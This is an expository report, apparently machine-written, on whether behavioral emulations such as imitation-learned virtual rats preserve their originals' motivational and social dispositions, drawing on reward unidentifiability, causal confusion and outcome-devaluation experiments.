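# Testing whether a behavioral emulation preserves motivational and social dispositions

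## What a behavioral emulation is and what it might lose

A behavioral emulation is a model fitted to reproduce what a particular animal or person does, or what animals of a certain kind do. Examples include a virtual rat that learned to move from recordings of real rats and a chatbot that imitates a person's writing. Such a model may match every recording of the original and still lack the tendencies behind the behavior, such as what the original wants, what it would give up to get it, and how it treats others.

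One of the plainest proposals for building such a model, "Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads" (short for low fidelity), came from a group at a two-day workshop that the non-profit Foresight Institute held near Oxford in May 2023 for about thirty researchers. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a plan to record a mouse's whole life on video and audio, then fit an artificial neural network to drive a virtual mouse. To help check the match, researchers would compare the model of the mouse at age two with the real mouse's reactions to new tasks, and would also scan the wiring of the animal's brain. The tasks would have to come first because the scan destroys the brain. The group estimated that the project would cost around $10 million. The participants voted to give the workshop's three small grants, the largest of which was $3,000, to other projects.

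Jacob Cannell, who belonged to the group, has explained the reasoning behind it. He thinks building a brain model up from every low-level detail of neuroscience is far too complex and costly, and unnecessary if the goal is functional equivalence, meaning a model that does what the mouse does. He argues that enough informative data on a system's inputs and outputs indirectly encode the computation that connects them, so a network trained on the data can recover some of that computation. Machine learning researchers call this distillation. For example, Cannell says that a network trained on huge collections of images paired with written descriptions is partly distilling the visual systems of the people who wrote the descriptions.

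Cannell claims only that training recovers some subset of the original's structure, and which subset it recovers determines which dispositions the emulation keeps. The data encode the parts of the computation that affected the output during recording. Image descriptions vary with what the writer saw, so a network can learn about seeing from them, but they hardly vary with whether the writer was hungry. Similarly, a film of a mouse whose food hopper is never empty carries very little information about what the mouse would do for food after a day without any.

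### Emulation and simulation

The older idea of brain emulation works in the opposite direction, from parts to behavior. In 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute published a roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom for "whole brain emulation", which means scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way. On their account, the builders would need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but not an understanding of the whole system.

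Sandberg and Bostrom also drew a line between emulation and simulation, and gave it a mathematical form. Let a system have an internal state *x*, which changes according to a rule *f* as inputs *I* arrive, and let it produce outputs *O* according to a rule *g*:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A second system, with rules *F* and *G*, simulates the first if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same series of inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, except that the states may be labeled differently. An emulation therefore produces those outputs through the same internal steps, which a simulation need not do.

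Recent writers on brain emulation keep to this usage. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), Schons calls a model that only matches outward behavior a "simulation" and gives large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as the leading example. On that usage the lo-fi mouse would be a simulation, at least until the brain scan showed otherwise. Other researchers use "emulation" more freely. *MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents software that learns from recorded movement alone, and its subtitle is "Neuromechanical Emulation of Animal Behavior". This report follows the freer usage, so a behavioral emulation counts as an emulation whether or not it copies the brain. "The original" means the animal, person or population that it is supposed to reproduce.

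Read strictly, the definition of a simulation covers any series of inputs that the original might receive. A lifetime of film contains only one such series. So even a model that fits the film perfectly has not been shown to be a simulation, let alone an emulation, because nobody knows how it would respond to the inputs of a different life.

We shouldn't expect even a good model to predict each movement. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences grow until two runs have nothing in common. They ask only that an emulation stay within the range expected of the original. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a survey of what neuroscience might offer AI safety, compare this to the difference between weather and climate. A virtual beaver need not do exactly what the real beaver does tomorrow,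 but it should behave as beavers typically do, even in surroundings it wasn't trained in.

### Learning by imitation

The usual way to build a behavioral emulation is imitation learning, which trains a model to produce the actions that a demonstrator took in the same situations. In the simplest version, the data pair each situation with the demonstrator's action, and training adjusts the network until its actions come close to the recorded ones. Cameras capture how an animal's limbs moved but not the forces that moved them, so Zhang and colleagues put a jointed model of a rat's body into a physics simulator and trained a network to control it by trial and error, rewarding it for staying close to the recorded poses and penalizing wasted energy. On recordings kept out of training, the typical error was about 7 millimeters, under 5% of the rat's body length. Mistakes accumulate over time, because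 a small slip puts the body in a position that the recording never contained, and the next action starts from there. Zhang and colleagues stopped a run whenever the virtual rat strayed too far from its reference, and about 83% of runs lasted two minutes, after training on five-second clips.

These figures measure how well the network follows a given path. At every step, it receives the next several poses from the recording, relative to the body's current position, and computes how to reach them. Zhang and colleagues call the compressed form of those poses a "motor intention". The name suits research on movement, but this intention covers only a fraction of a second and comes directly from the recording. The network did not learn why the rat crossed the arena. *The digital sphinx* put a worm's brain in control of a fly's body and showed that a model can also look alive when its design makes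 no biological sense.

### What the camera does not record

Suppose a woman drives the same quiet road to work for ten years and no child ever runs out in front of her car. She would almost certainly brake if one did. Ten years of dashboard camera footage would show her speed, her position in the lane and her stops at the lights, but would never show her braking for a child. The footage records her surface behavior, which means recorded movements, choices or words, described without reference to their causes. Her readiness to brake is a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way if certain conditions arise. She has this disposition even if those conditions never arise. A model fitted to the footage could reproduce her commute to the meter without having the same tendency.

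The virtual rat in *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) learned to move from one hour of recordings in an open circular arena. The recordings showed walking, rearing, grooming and sitting still. Real rats also trot and gallop, but the recordings showed neither because they contained no long or fast runs. The researchers then rewarded the model for reaching set speeds, and it developed something like a trot and a gallop at the higher speeds. They compared 18 features of its gait with measurements from real rats. The average gap was 0.59 standard deviations for walking, 1.19 for trotting and 1.91 for galloping, so the resemblance weakened as the model moved further from the recorded behavior. In the same test, the earlier MIMIC-MJX system could not exceed 0.5 meters per second, which someone who had only watched the two models walk slowly would have had little reason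 to expect.

This is somewhat encouraging for Cannell's argument. Some of what the recording left out was recoverable, presumably because a rat's body and the laws of physics limit the number of good ways to run. It is much less clear whether anything similar limits what a rat might want.

A motivational disposition is a tendency to seek or avoid something, with an effort that varies with internal states such as hunger. A sated rat will usually do less for a treat than a starved one. The virtual rat moves like a real rat, and it learned to follow a scent to treats scattered around an arena, but only because the researchers' formula rewarded it for each treat. Its inputs were the direction of the scent and the state of its own body, such as joint angles, touch and balance. None of these inputs represented hunger, so a large meal could not reduce the model's effort to get more treats.

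The model also lacks evidence about social dispositions, which are tendencies to approach, bond with, help or attack other individuals. Its hour of training data includes nothing that one rat did toward another, so any response it made to a companion would not be based on how rats treat each other. Longer recordings would help. Netholabs, a British startup, studies brain activity during natural behavior over extended periods. Its stated ultimate goal is to develop scaling laws (rules for how results improve with more data and computing power) for whole-brain emulation and the uploading of human minds. But even a complete record of a life would cover only the conditions that occurred in it.

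### What the emulation is for

No model will preserve every disposition of its original, and how much a given loss matters depends on why anyone wanted the emulation.

One hope is that software derived from people will inherit humane motives. The Foresight Institute report presents whole brain emulation as a route to software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". Mineault and colleagues consider a cheaper alternative, the "embodied digital twin", which would learn to imitate people from brain recordings as well as behavior. They suggest that the brain data might steer a model toward the small share of intelligent systems that are safe for people, though they say this premise "will need careful examination". They also call the inheritance of human values a double-edged sword, because aggression and the pursuit of power could be inherited too. The case for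 expecting humane motives is weaker for a behavioral emulation in the narrow sense than for either of these, because it lacks the brain data that were supposed to steer the model.

The dispositions that matter for this purpose are also among the hardest to find in a record. They are how the emulation would treat people who could not resist it, and how it would act while running many times faster than the people in charge of it. Diaries and home videos don't show either. They may show plenty of decent conduct among equals, but that is only indirect evidence.

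Replacing laboratory animals is a more modest goal. Zhang and colleagues want to make the virtual animal "a practical experimental subject" in which an experimenter can repeatedly disable the same part of the same network. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, mention clinicians who would like a quick way to test treatments for neurological and psychiatric illness. Schons expects such models to streamline drug experiments without replacing them, much as flight simulation has not replaced wind tunnels. For this work, the emulation has to represent a population rather than an individual. It can lose one mouse's quirks, but it has to preserve how mice in general respond to a drug, to hunger or to isolation. A virtual rat that walks well but has no hunger, for example, is no use for testing an appetite suppressant. The validity criteria for animal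 models of disease are meant to check this kind of resemblance.

People who want to continue a particular person need almost the reverse, since traits that everyone shares matter little for this purpose. Cannell told the workshop that personal continuation, or immortality, was one of the two main motives for brain emulation, and the 2008 roadmap mentions back-up copies and "digital immortality". Gwern, in *WBE and DRL*, describes using brain recordings to train networks that imitate an average brain rather than a specific one. Such a network might be adequate as an assistant, but it would be worthless to someone hoping to get a dead brother back. The roadmap calls the relevant level of success "individual brain emulation". The emulation should resemble the original brain's activity more than any other brain does and keep most of its memories and skills. If the original was an animal, someone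 who knew the animal should be able to recognize it in the emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom found a further level, emulation of personal identity, too poorly understood to examine.

Zanichelli and colleagues give an example of how such a continuation could fail. A language model trained on someone's diary may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, whereas the diarist would have remembered it or admitted to having forgotten. The same could happen with attachments. The diary may not record whom the diarist would have forgiven, or which promise she would have kept even if keeping it hurt her, and the model will answer anyway.

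Cannell's other motive was economic, the use of uploaded brains as workers. An employer would want the original's skills and reliability but might be glad to lose the original's tendency to get bored. These purposes can conflict, since an emulation meant to continue a vindictive man should be vindictive too, while one meant to be safe should not. Mineault and colleagues favor copying selectively, keeping the capacity for cooperation and leaving out known human failings. This is sensible for safety, but it gives up fidelity to any one person. A test of whether an emulation has kept its original's dispositions therefore has to specify beforehand which dispositions it means and who the original is.

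## Why recorded behavior does not settle the motive

Overnight, a rat can start to want something that has only ever disgusted it. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained twelve rats in a chamber where a metal lever slid out of the wall before salt water flowed through a tube into the rat's mouth. The water was 9% salt, about three times as salty as the sea, and the rats gaped in disgust at it. A lever on the opposite wall appeared before sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The rats did not need to press any of them. After at least 50 pairings, they approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

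One night the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate a severe sodium shortage. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* notes that laboratory animals almost never run short of sodium because their food contains plenty, so the state was new to these rats. The next day the researchers presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it within seconds, sniffed it and gnawed it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. None had tasted the salt water since the injections, so none could have learned that it would now taste good. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them keen on levers in general. Several days later, when their sodium was back to normal, they partly went back to avoiding the salt lever.

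Suppose someone had fitted a behavioral emulation to everything these rats did before the injections. The rats moved away every time the salt lever came out, so the model would learn to predict avoidance. It would also pass a test on held-out recordings, since the rats moved away in those too. Adding blood sodium as an input would not help, because it hardly changed during training and the model would not learn to use it. On the first trial after the injections, the model would predict avoidance and be wrong about essentially every rat.

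Robinson and Berridge describe the change with an equation from the earlier computational model. Leaving out a term for later events, the pull of a cue is *r* + log *κ*, where *r* is the value the rat has learned for the cue and *κ* (kappa) is a factor set by the current state of the body and brain. During training, *κ* is 1, so log *κ* is 0. If *r* is −2, for example, the rat stays away. If sodium shortage then raises *κ* to 20, the sum is about +1 and the rat approaches. Because all of the training took place at *κ* = 1, a rat whose *κ* never changed would have left the same training record.

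A modeler who already knew about sodium could build the need for it into the model by hand. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* does roughly this, adding a "drive" term that grows as the body departs from its set point. But that knowledge comes from physiology and from experiments on other rats, and it can mislead. A modeler who assumed that a rat short of salt will want salt would correctly predict its response to the lever that signals salt, but would be wrong about some tasks in which the rat has to work for it. Robinson and Berridge mention earlier studies in which rats newly short of salt failed to perform an action that would have earned it until they had tasted salt again in their new state.

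### Different rewards, same behavior

The salt lever is an extreme case because the condition that mattered never occurred during training. But even a complete record of what an animal does in every situation it can reach does not fully determine what it wants. This has been proved in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents to collect numerical rewards.

Let *s* be an agent's state, *a* the action it takes and *s*′ the state that follows. A reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) assigns a number to each such step. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward *k* steps away counts *γ*ᵏ times as much as one now. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected total of discounted rewards.

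Now pick any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding

*γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward for every step leaves the optimal policy unchanged. To see why, follow an agent from state *s*₀ to *s*₁ to *s*₂ and add up the extra amounts with discounting: [*γ*Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + *γ*[*γ*Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first. Over a long run the sum is just −Φ(*s*₀). Since the agent starts in *s*₀ whatever it does next, every plan gains or loses the same amount and the best plan is still the best.

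Suppose a rat has two states, nest and feeder, and at each step can stay or cross to the other, with *γ* = 0.9. Rat A gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends at the feeder and 0 for every step that ends at the nest. Rat B gets the same rewards plus the extra amounts, with Φ equal to 0 for the nest and 10 for the feeder.

| Step | Rat A's reward | Added amount | Rat B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
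| Nest to feeder | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 10 |
| Stay at feeder | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 0 |
| Feeder to nest | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 |
| Stay at nest | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

Rat A enjoys being at the feeder, which is worth 1 per step. Rat B gets nothing from being there, but loves arriving (worth 10) and hates leaving (worth −10). For both, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%. Crossing to the feeder and staying is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 to A, and waiting in the nest for one step first makes it worth 9. The same two plans are worth 10 and 9 to B. Once at the feeder, staying is worth 10 to A and a trip to the nest and back is worth 9, while for B these are worth 0 and −1. Both rats go to the feeder and stay. The better choice is always worth exactly 1 more, so even if the rats sometimes choose wrongly, and do so less often when the difference is larger,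 their records will look the same.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) works out how much stays unknown for agents that slip in this way. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behavior. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are *n* × *k* unknown rewards. The agent's choice probabilities supply only *n* × (*k* − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, and this leaves *n* numbers free. The example has four unknown rewards and two informative probabilities, so two numbers can take any value. The behavior therefore doesn't show how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from the state it leads to.

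Recording more of the same behavior does not settle the motive. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that several reward functions often fit equally well even with infinite data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes exactly which changes to the reward function leave the fit unchanged in a fixed environment. One can add a potential, as above, or arbitrarily change the rewards for states and actions that never occur. The salt-starved rat is an example of the second kind of ambiguity.

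The first kind of ambiguity may be harmless to an emulation, depending on what rat B's rewards attach to. If B enjoys moving from nest to feeder and dislikes moving back, whether it walks or is carried, the theorem holds in any surroundings and A and B will never act differently. But B may instead enjoy *choosing* to set out for the feeder and dislike *choosing* to leave it. Suppose an experimenter carries the rat back to the nest each time it chooses to stay at the feeder. If A's rewards also attach to its choices, A still collects 1 on every step, worth 10 in all, and should be indifferent to the experimenter. B collects 10 on every second step, worth about 53 in all, and would work to keep the experimenter coming.

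### Goals and decision procedures

All of this assumes that the animal is reasonably good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward function *R* and a "planner" *p*, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the agent's biases. Observers see only the policy *p*(*R*). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy.

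Three of the pairs of planner and reward that fit any behavior give different explanations for the rat at the salt lever. The rat may want nothing and approach as a fixed reflex. It may be competent but short-sighted, and get a reward for doing exactly what it does. Or it may get a penalty for doing exactly what it does and have a planner that always picks the worst option.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation makes the problem worse. Once someone has a description of the policy, each of the three pairs takes only a few more lines of code, whereas a sensible account of an animal's goals and biases takes many. For any sensible pair, flipping the sign of both the reward and the planner gives a pair of nearly the same length with the opposite goal. They concede that length depends on the programming language and that a contrived language could reverse the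 result. Watching the agent in more environments does not necessarily help. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that behavior alone cannot supply them.

This ambiguity is less damaging to behavioral emulation than it sounds, because the competing pairs of goals and planner describe the motive differently but imply the same behavior. A model that reproduced the original's whole policy, including in situations nobody recorded, would have the original's dispositions whichever pair was correct. The ambiguity matters when someone wants to keep the goals and improve the planner. To copy a person's kindness but not her lapses of temper, for instance, someone has to decide which of her outbursts were lapses.

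### Causal confusion

An emulation fitted by imitation learning can attach an action to the wrong feature of the situation, even though it usually has no explicit reward function to get wrong. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a network that learns to drive from a view of the windshield and dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings very well. On the road, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light is off, and the light is off because it has not braked. An identical network trained with the dashboard covered drives well.

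De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by another group, which trained two networks to play a realistic driving game, one with a history of the car's recent positions and one without. The network with the history predicted held-out demonstrations better, with a perplexity (a measure of surprise, where lower is better) of 0.834 against 0.989. But it drove much worse, covering about half the distance and averaging 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The same thing happened in the video game Pong when de Haan and colleagues printed the player's previous move in a corner of the screen. In both games, the worse model scored higher on the most obvious test of an emulation, accuracy on held-out recordings.

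Recordings of caged mice often leave the motive for a behavior unclear. For example, mice eat mostly at night, so in a film of an undisturbed cage, feeding coincides with both hunger and darkness, but only the darkness is visible. A model that learned to eat when the lights go out would predict mealtimes well, but it would also predict a meal for a mouse that someone had just fed until it was full.

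De Haan and colleagues propose to find the true causes by intervening. They train a single network to act on any chosen subset of its inputs, then look for situations where different subsets lead to different actions and ask the expert what to do there. When they cannot ask the expert, they run the network on different subsets and see which earns the most reward. Asking the expert only in these situations took far fewer questions than the standard method of repeatedly consulting an expert. The approach assumes that the inputs include the true cause, and a film of a hungry mouse may not include it.

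Researchers have since found the problem in many settings and addressed it case by case. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with imitators that repeat the previous action. In *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learning to make coffee always sees the cup beside a bowl, and may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where the human demonstrator was looking to guide the network toward what mattered. Learning from stated preferences instead of actions does not eliminate the problem. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes robot experiments in which learned rewards relied on the wrong features even after large numbers of human comparisons.

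As of November 2026, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call this whole family of problems "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". They say no individual fix has been shown to carry over to another case, and they cite robot models that tie their actions to the camera angle and ignore the instruction. They also cite a dissenting view that the real cause is feedback that carries the model into situations unlike its training data.

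Guo and colleagues add a case that no amount of data can fix. A large robot model proposes an action, a human operator overrides it, and a small add-on network learns the difference between the two. If the add-on also receives the proposed action as an input, it can cancel the proposal exactly and then has to learn the operator's entire action, which is too much for a small network with few examples. When they withheld that input, two hours of human data raised the robot's success at plugging a connector into a socket from 10.0% to 53.3%. This fix was easy because they knew which input to remove, but nobody has a list of the inputs to remove for a mouse.

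### From copied movements to pursued goals

Researchers can measure how close present imitators come to copying a goal. In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) show a robot a video of a person doing a task, then put the robot in a scene that differs from the video by a set level, without telling it which level it faces. For example, the person in the video might make tea with a tea bag. At the lowest level, the robot has the same objects in the same places and can copy the motion. At the next level, the tea bag has moved. At the level after that, loose leaves replace the bag. At the top level, there is only matcha powder, which the robot has to mix instead of steep.

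Four models controlled real robots on five tasks that were not in their main training data, after ten practice demonstrations per task. Human judges decided whether the models had succeeded.

| Level | What differs from the video | What the robot can still match | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The movement | 42% |
| L1 | Positions of the objects | The final state of the objects | 42% |
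| L2 | Appearance or shape of the objects | The task | 39% |
| L3 | Kind and function of the objects | The purpose | 29% |

XSkill, the best model at the lower levels, dropped the most, from 56% at L2 to 29% at L3. Another model scored 33% at both levels, so the average drop comes largely from models that scored higher at L2. Without practice on the new tasks, no model exceeded 13% in simulation, though judges gave XSkill 29% on real robots.

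These scores are for the models Zhou and colleagues tested, with their vision or language components frozen, and don't show the best that AI can do. Guo and colleagues got 99.6% on a different robot benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, using only careful prompting of OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra. Zhou and colleagues conclude that scaling up the data or the part of the model that produces actions is unlikely to be enough to produce imitation of intent. Their own results support scaling slightly more than that, since training on 45 tasks instead of 15 raised success after practice at every level, including L3. Each task also had only one substitution per level, so a different replacement for the tea might have given a different score.

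The levels are useful for sorting tests of an emulation. A virtual rat that tracks recorded poses has passed something like L0. But even L3 does not test for a motivational disposition. A robot that makes matcha because there is no tea has inferred what the person in the video was trying to do. The video contains no evidence about whether she would have bothered if she weren't thirsty, or if the kettle were two floors down.

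### What kind of variety helps

Defenders of behavioral emulation can fairly reply that the proofs of ambiguity concern a record made under one set of conditions, and that a richer record can remove much of the ambiguity. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose the environments. If the observer can freely choose where actions lead, she can recover the reward as fully as theory allows with a small number of experiments, which grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Cao and colleagues show that two environments are typically enough to determine the reward up to a constant that doesn't affect behavior, provided that actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two. Observing two agents with the same wants but different patience can also be enough.

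These results assume that the agent's patience is known, but an animal's patience isn't. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tried to infer the discount factors, which measure patience, along with the reward. In a toy problem with two experts, every guess at the discount factors could be paired with a reward function that explained the behavior perfectly, and about 40% of those reward functions did badly on new tasks. But an emulation does not need the exact reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a proof that predictions can carry over to a new environment without it, if the environments already observed differ enough that none is a weighted mixture of the others.

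Another thousand hours of recording in the same cage would add almost no evidence about the motive. The observations have to include situations that separate factors that normally occur together, such as hunger and darkness, or going to the feeder and getting to stay there.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives an example in which an observer cannot predict an AI's choice from its recorded behavior. The AI chooses between two treatments and has learned precisely how each works in its usual patients, 40% of whom have a certain level of blood pressure. It must then choose for patients taking another drug that holds everyone at that level. One model of the world that fits all the data gives the first treatment a 20% success rate in these patients and the second 80%. Another model fits the data equally well and gives 80% and 40%. The AI could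 hold either model, so the observer cannot tell which treatment it will pick. Both models fit because unmeasured traits, such as fitness, affect both blood pressure and recovery, so people who naturally have that blood pressure are a poor guide to people who have it because of a drug.

Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can rule out more of an agent's choices when the new condition was already common in the record, and still more with data from other interventions. If the observer knows that something will change but not how, no amount of data rules out any choice. These results assume that the observer can see the agent's aim. If the aim is hidden and the observer assumes nothing about it, as is roughly the case for someone watching a mouse, the predictions are again worthless.

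Inferring an animal's social dispositions requires observing it with different companions. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a leader and a follower who responds to the leader's strategy. If the observer sees only one fixed pair of strategies, it may be impossible to recover the follower's reward, even closely enough to predict the follower's best responses to other leaders. Similarly, filming a mouse for life with one docile cage mate provides little evidence of how it would treat an aggressive one.

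Some of the variety can come from other animals. Robinson and Berridge's rats reacted to the salt lever so uniformly that a model trained on several rats, some of them deprived of salt, might well predict how a rat that had never been deprived would respond. Experimenters can also make a valued reward worthless (outcome devaluation) and pool those results across animals. Pooling suits an emulation of rats in general, but it helps much less with an emulation of one particular person, because other people's data can't supply the traits that set her apart.

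## Experiments that reveal motivational and social dispositions

"This rat wants food" predicts nothing until someone adds what the rat would do if it were full, if the food made it sick or if the food cost ten times as much. One way to add all this is to write the disposition as a response function:

*B* = *f*(*S*, *I*, *C*)

*B* is a measured behavior, such as lever presses per minute. *S* is the animal's internal state, *I* is the incentive (what the animal can get and what it must do or endure to get it), and *C* is the context, including the place, the animal's training and any companions. An animal's behavior varies from minute to minute, so *f* gives the average and spread of *B*.

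A film of an undisturbed cage shows *B* for only a few combinations of *S*, *I* and *C*. An experiment changes one of these three and tries to hold the other two constant, as the sodium experiment did with *S* for the rats at the salt lever. Claims about dispositions then become predictions about changes, any of which can turn out false. If an animal wants food, pressing should rise with hunger and fall when the food becomes disgusting, and the animal should put up with more work for each piece of food when hungry than when fed. "It cares about its cagemate" might become the prediction that a rat will work harder to open a door when the cagemate behind it is in trouble than when the cagemate is comfortable. An emulation has kept the disposition to the extent that its response function changes as the original's does.

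### Making the reward worthless

Outcome devaluation lowers the value of a reward without changing the lever, the box or the training. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. They then taught one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food. Researchers usually create such an aversion by letting a rat eat the food and then injecting the rat with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer produced food, those with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed less than the controls.

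The empty food tray matters because if pellets still arrived, a rat could learn during the test that pressing now led to something nasty. Without pellets, it has to combine two things it learned separately, that the lever brings the pellet and that the pellet is disgusting. The control group rules out most other explanations. Those rats had also been ill and gone off a familiar food, so neither sickness nor general sluggishness explains the difference. Adams and Dickinson checked afterward that the two aversions were about equally strong.

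Here is an invented example with three emulations of one animal. All three match the training record exactly, at 20 presses a minute.

| | Training record | After aversion to the earned food | After aversion to a different food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 20 | 8 | 18 |
| Emulation A | 20 | 9 | 18 |
| Emulation B | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Emulation C | 20 | 9 | 9 |

The drop in pressing specific to the earned food is the difference between the last two columns. It is 10 presses a minute for the animal, 9 for A, and 0 for both B and C. Emulation B copied the pressing without any link between the lever and the pellet. Without the control, emulation C would look as good as A, but it slows down after any illness.

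Emulation B could still be accurate for a rat that has had long practice, since such an animal may press out of habit and keep pressing for food it would refuse to eat. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports that about 360 rewarded presses can create a habit when the lever works throughout the session. But when his group let the lever work only during a 30-second tone, rats still responded to devaluation after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. The predictability of the reward seems to explain the difference. Half of the tones brought no pellet, and habits formed when the researchers made every tone bring at least one. Bouton suggests that rats stop attending to what they are doing once the reward is certain.

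Habits were also easy to undo. In one experiment, eating an unrelated food for half an hour just before the test made habitual rats sensitive to devaluation again. Moving them to a different box did the same. So an emulation that stays at 20 may match a heavily trained rat in its usual box but not the same rat in a new one.

The effect of training is less regular than textbooks tend to suggest. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, devaluation reduced pressing after 16 sessions of training but not after two or eight. Rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* still responded to the devaluation of alcohol after at least 100 sessions, though some individuals became more sensitive with practice and others less. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to create habits in people through extra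 training. A tester therefore can't look up how an emulation should respond. The original, or animals like it, have to go through the same training schedule as the emulation, ideally in a short and a long version, each followed by tests in both a familiar and a new box. This gives four results to compare, which are much harder to match by chance than one.

Sometimes an animal or person keeps responding because the devaluation didn't work. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, discuss experiments in which people ate one snack until they were tired of it and then could earn more. Many kept pressing for it, and two research teams concluded that the task had created habits in a single day. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that these people still wanted the snack, perhaps for later. They repeated the experiment with 107 students, using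 money instead of snacks and turning one reward into a loss. This time most people adjusted. Persistent pressing was more common among those for whom the devaluation had been less effective, including some who had misunderstood the instructions. A reanalysis of the two earlier data sets found the same pattern. Before calling an emulation habitual, a tester should therefore offer it the devalued food and check whether it refuses to eat.

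A more detailed version of the test measures which actions change first. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. After one bout of illness, the rats did less of the second action but as much of the first as before. Only rats that had tasted the sugar water again since the illness cut back on the first action too. Earlier experiments elsewhere had found a drop in pressing without a second taste, so the need for one may depend on the apparatus. An emulation that stored a single value for sugar water and consulted it before every action would pass the simple test but fail this one, because it would cut back on both actions at once.

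Modelers already run devaluation tests on simulated animals. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* gives an agent a reward of 1 for pressing a lever and then going to the food tray, changes the reward to −1 to represent poisoned food, and tests the agent again. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* notes that researchers treat reproducing the devaluation effect as a key check on models of this kind. But these models were built with an explicit value for food. A network fitted to film may have no such value to change, and if a tester retrains it on an added reward, the new behavior mostly shows that the retraining worked. The fair procedure is to let the virtual animal eat the pellets, make it ill through whatever bodily inputs it has, and return it to a lever that no longer delivers anything.

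### Raising the price and making needs compete

Devaluation tests whether a reward matters to a behavior. To measure how much it matters, researchers often use a progressive-ratio schedule, in which the first pellet requires one lever press, the next requires two, and later ones require perhaps four, six, nine and so on until the animal gives up. Its breakpoint is the number of presses it made for the last pellet it earned. Suppose a rat's breakpoint is 50 when it is hungry and 12 when it is fed. Because the 50 depends partly on how stiff the lever is, the change in breakpoint with hunger is more useful than either number alone.

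Several things besides how much a rat wants food can change when it stops pressing a lever to get it. A restless rat presses everything more, so experimenters add a second lever that does nothing and check that presses on it have not also risen. A rat with a sore leg gives up early, but it also presses slowly when a pellet takes only a few presses, and it eats as much free food as usual. Pellets that require more presses also take longer to earn, so an impatient rat can look like a lazy one. A comparison schedule that increases the wait but not the number of presses can separate the two. Giving up is also ambiguous in other tests, such as the forced swim test, which scores how soon a rodent in a tank of water stops struggling.

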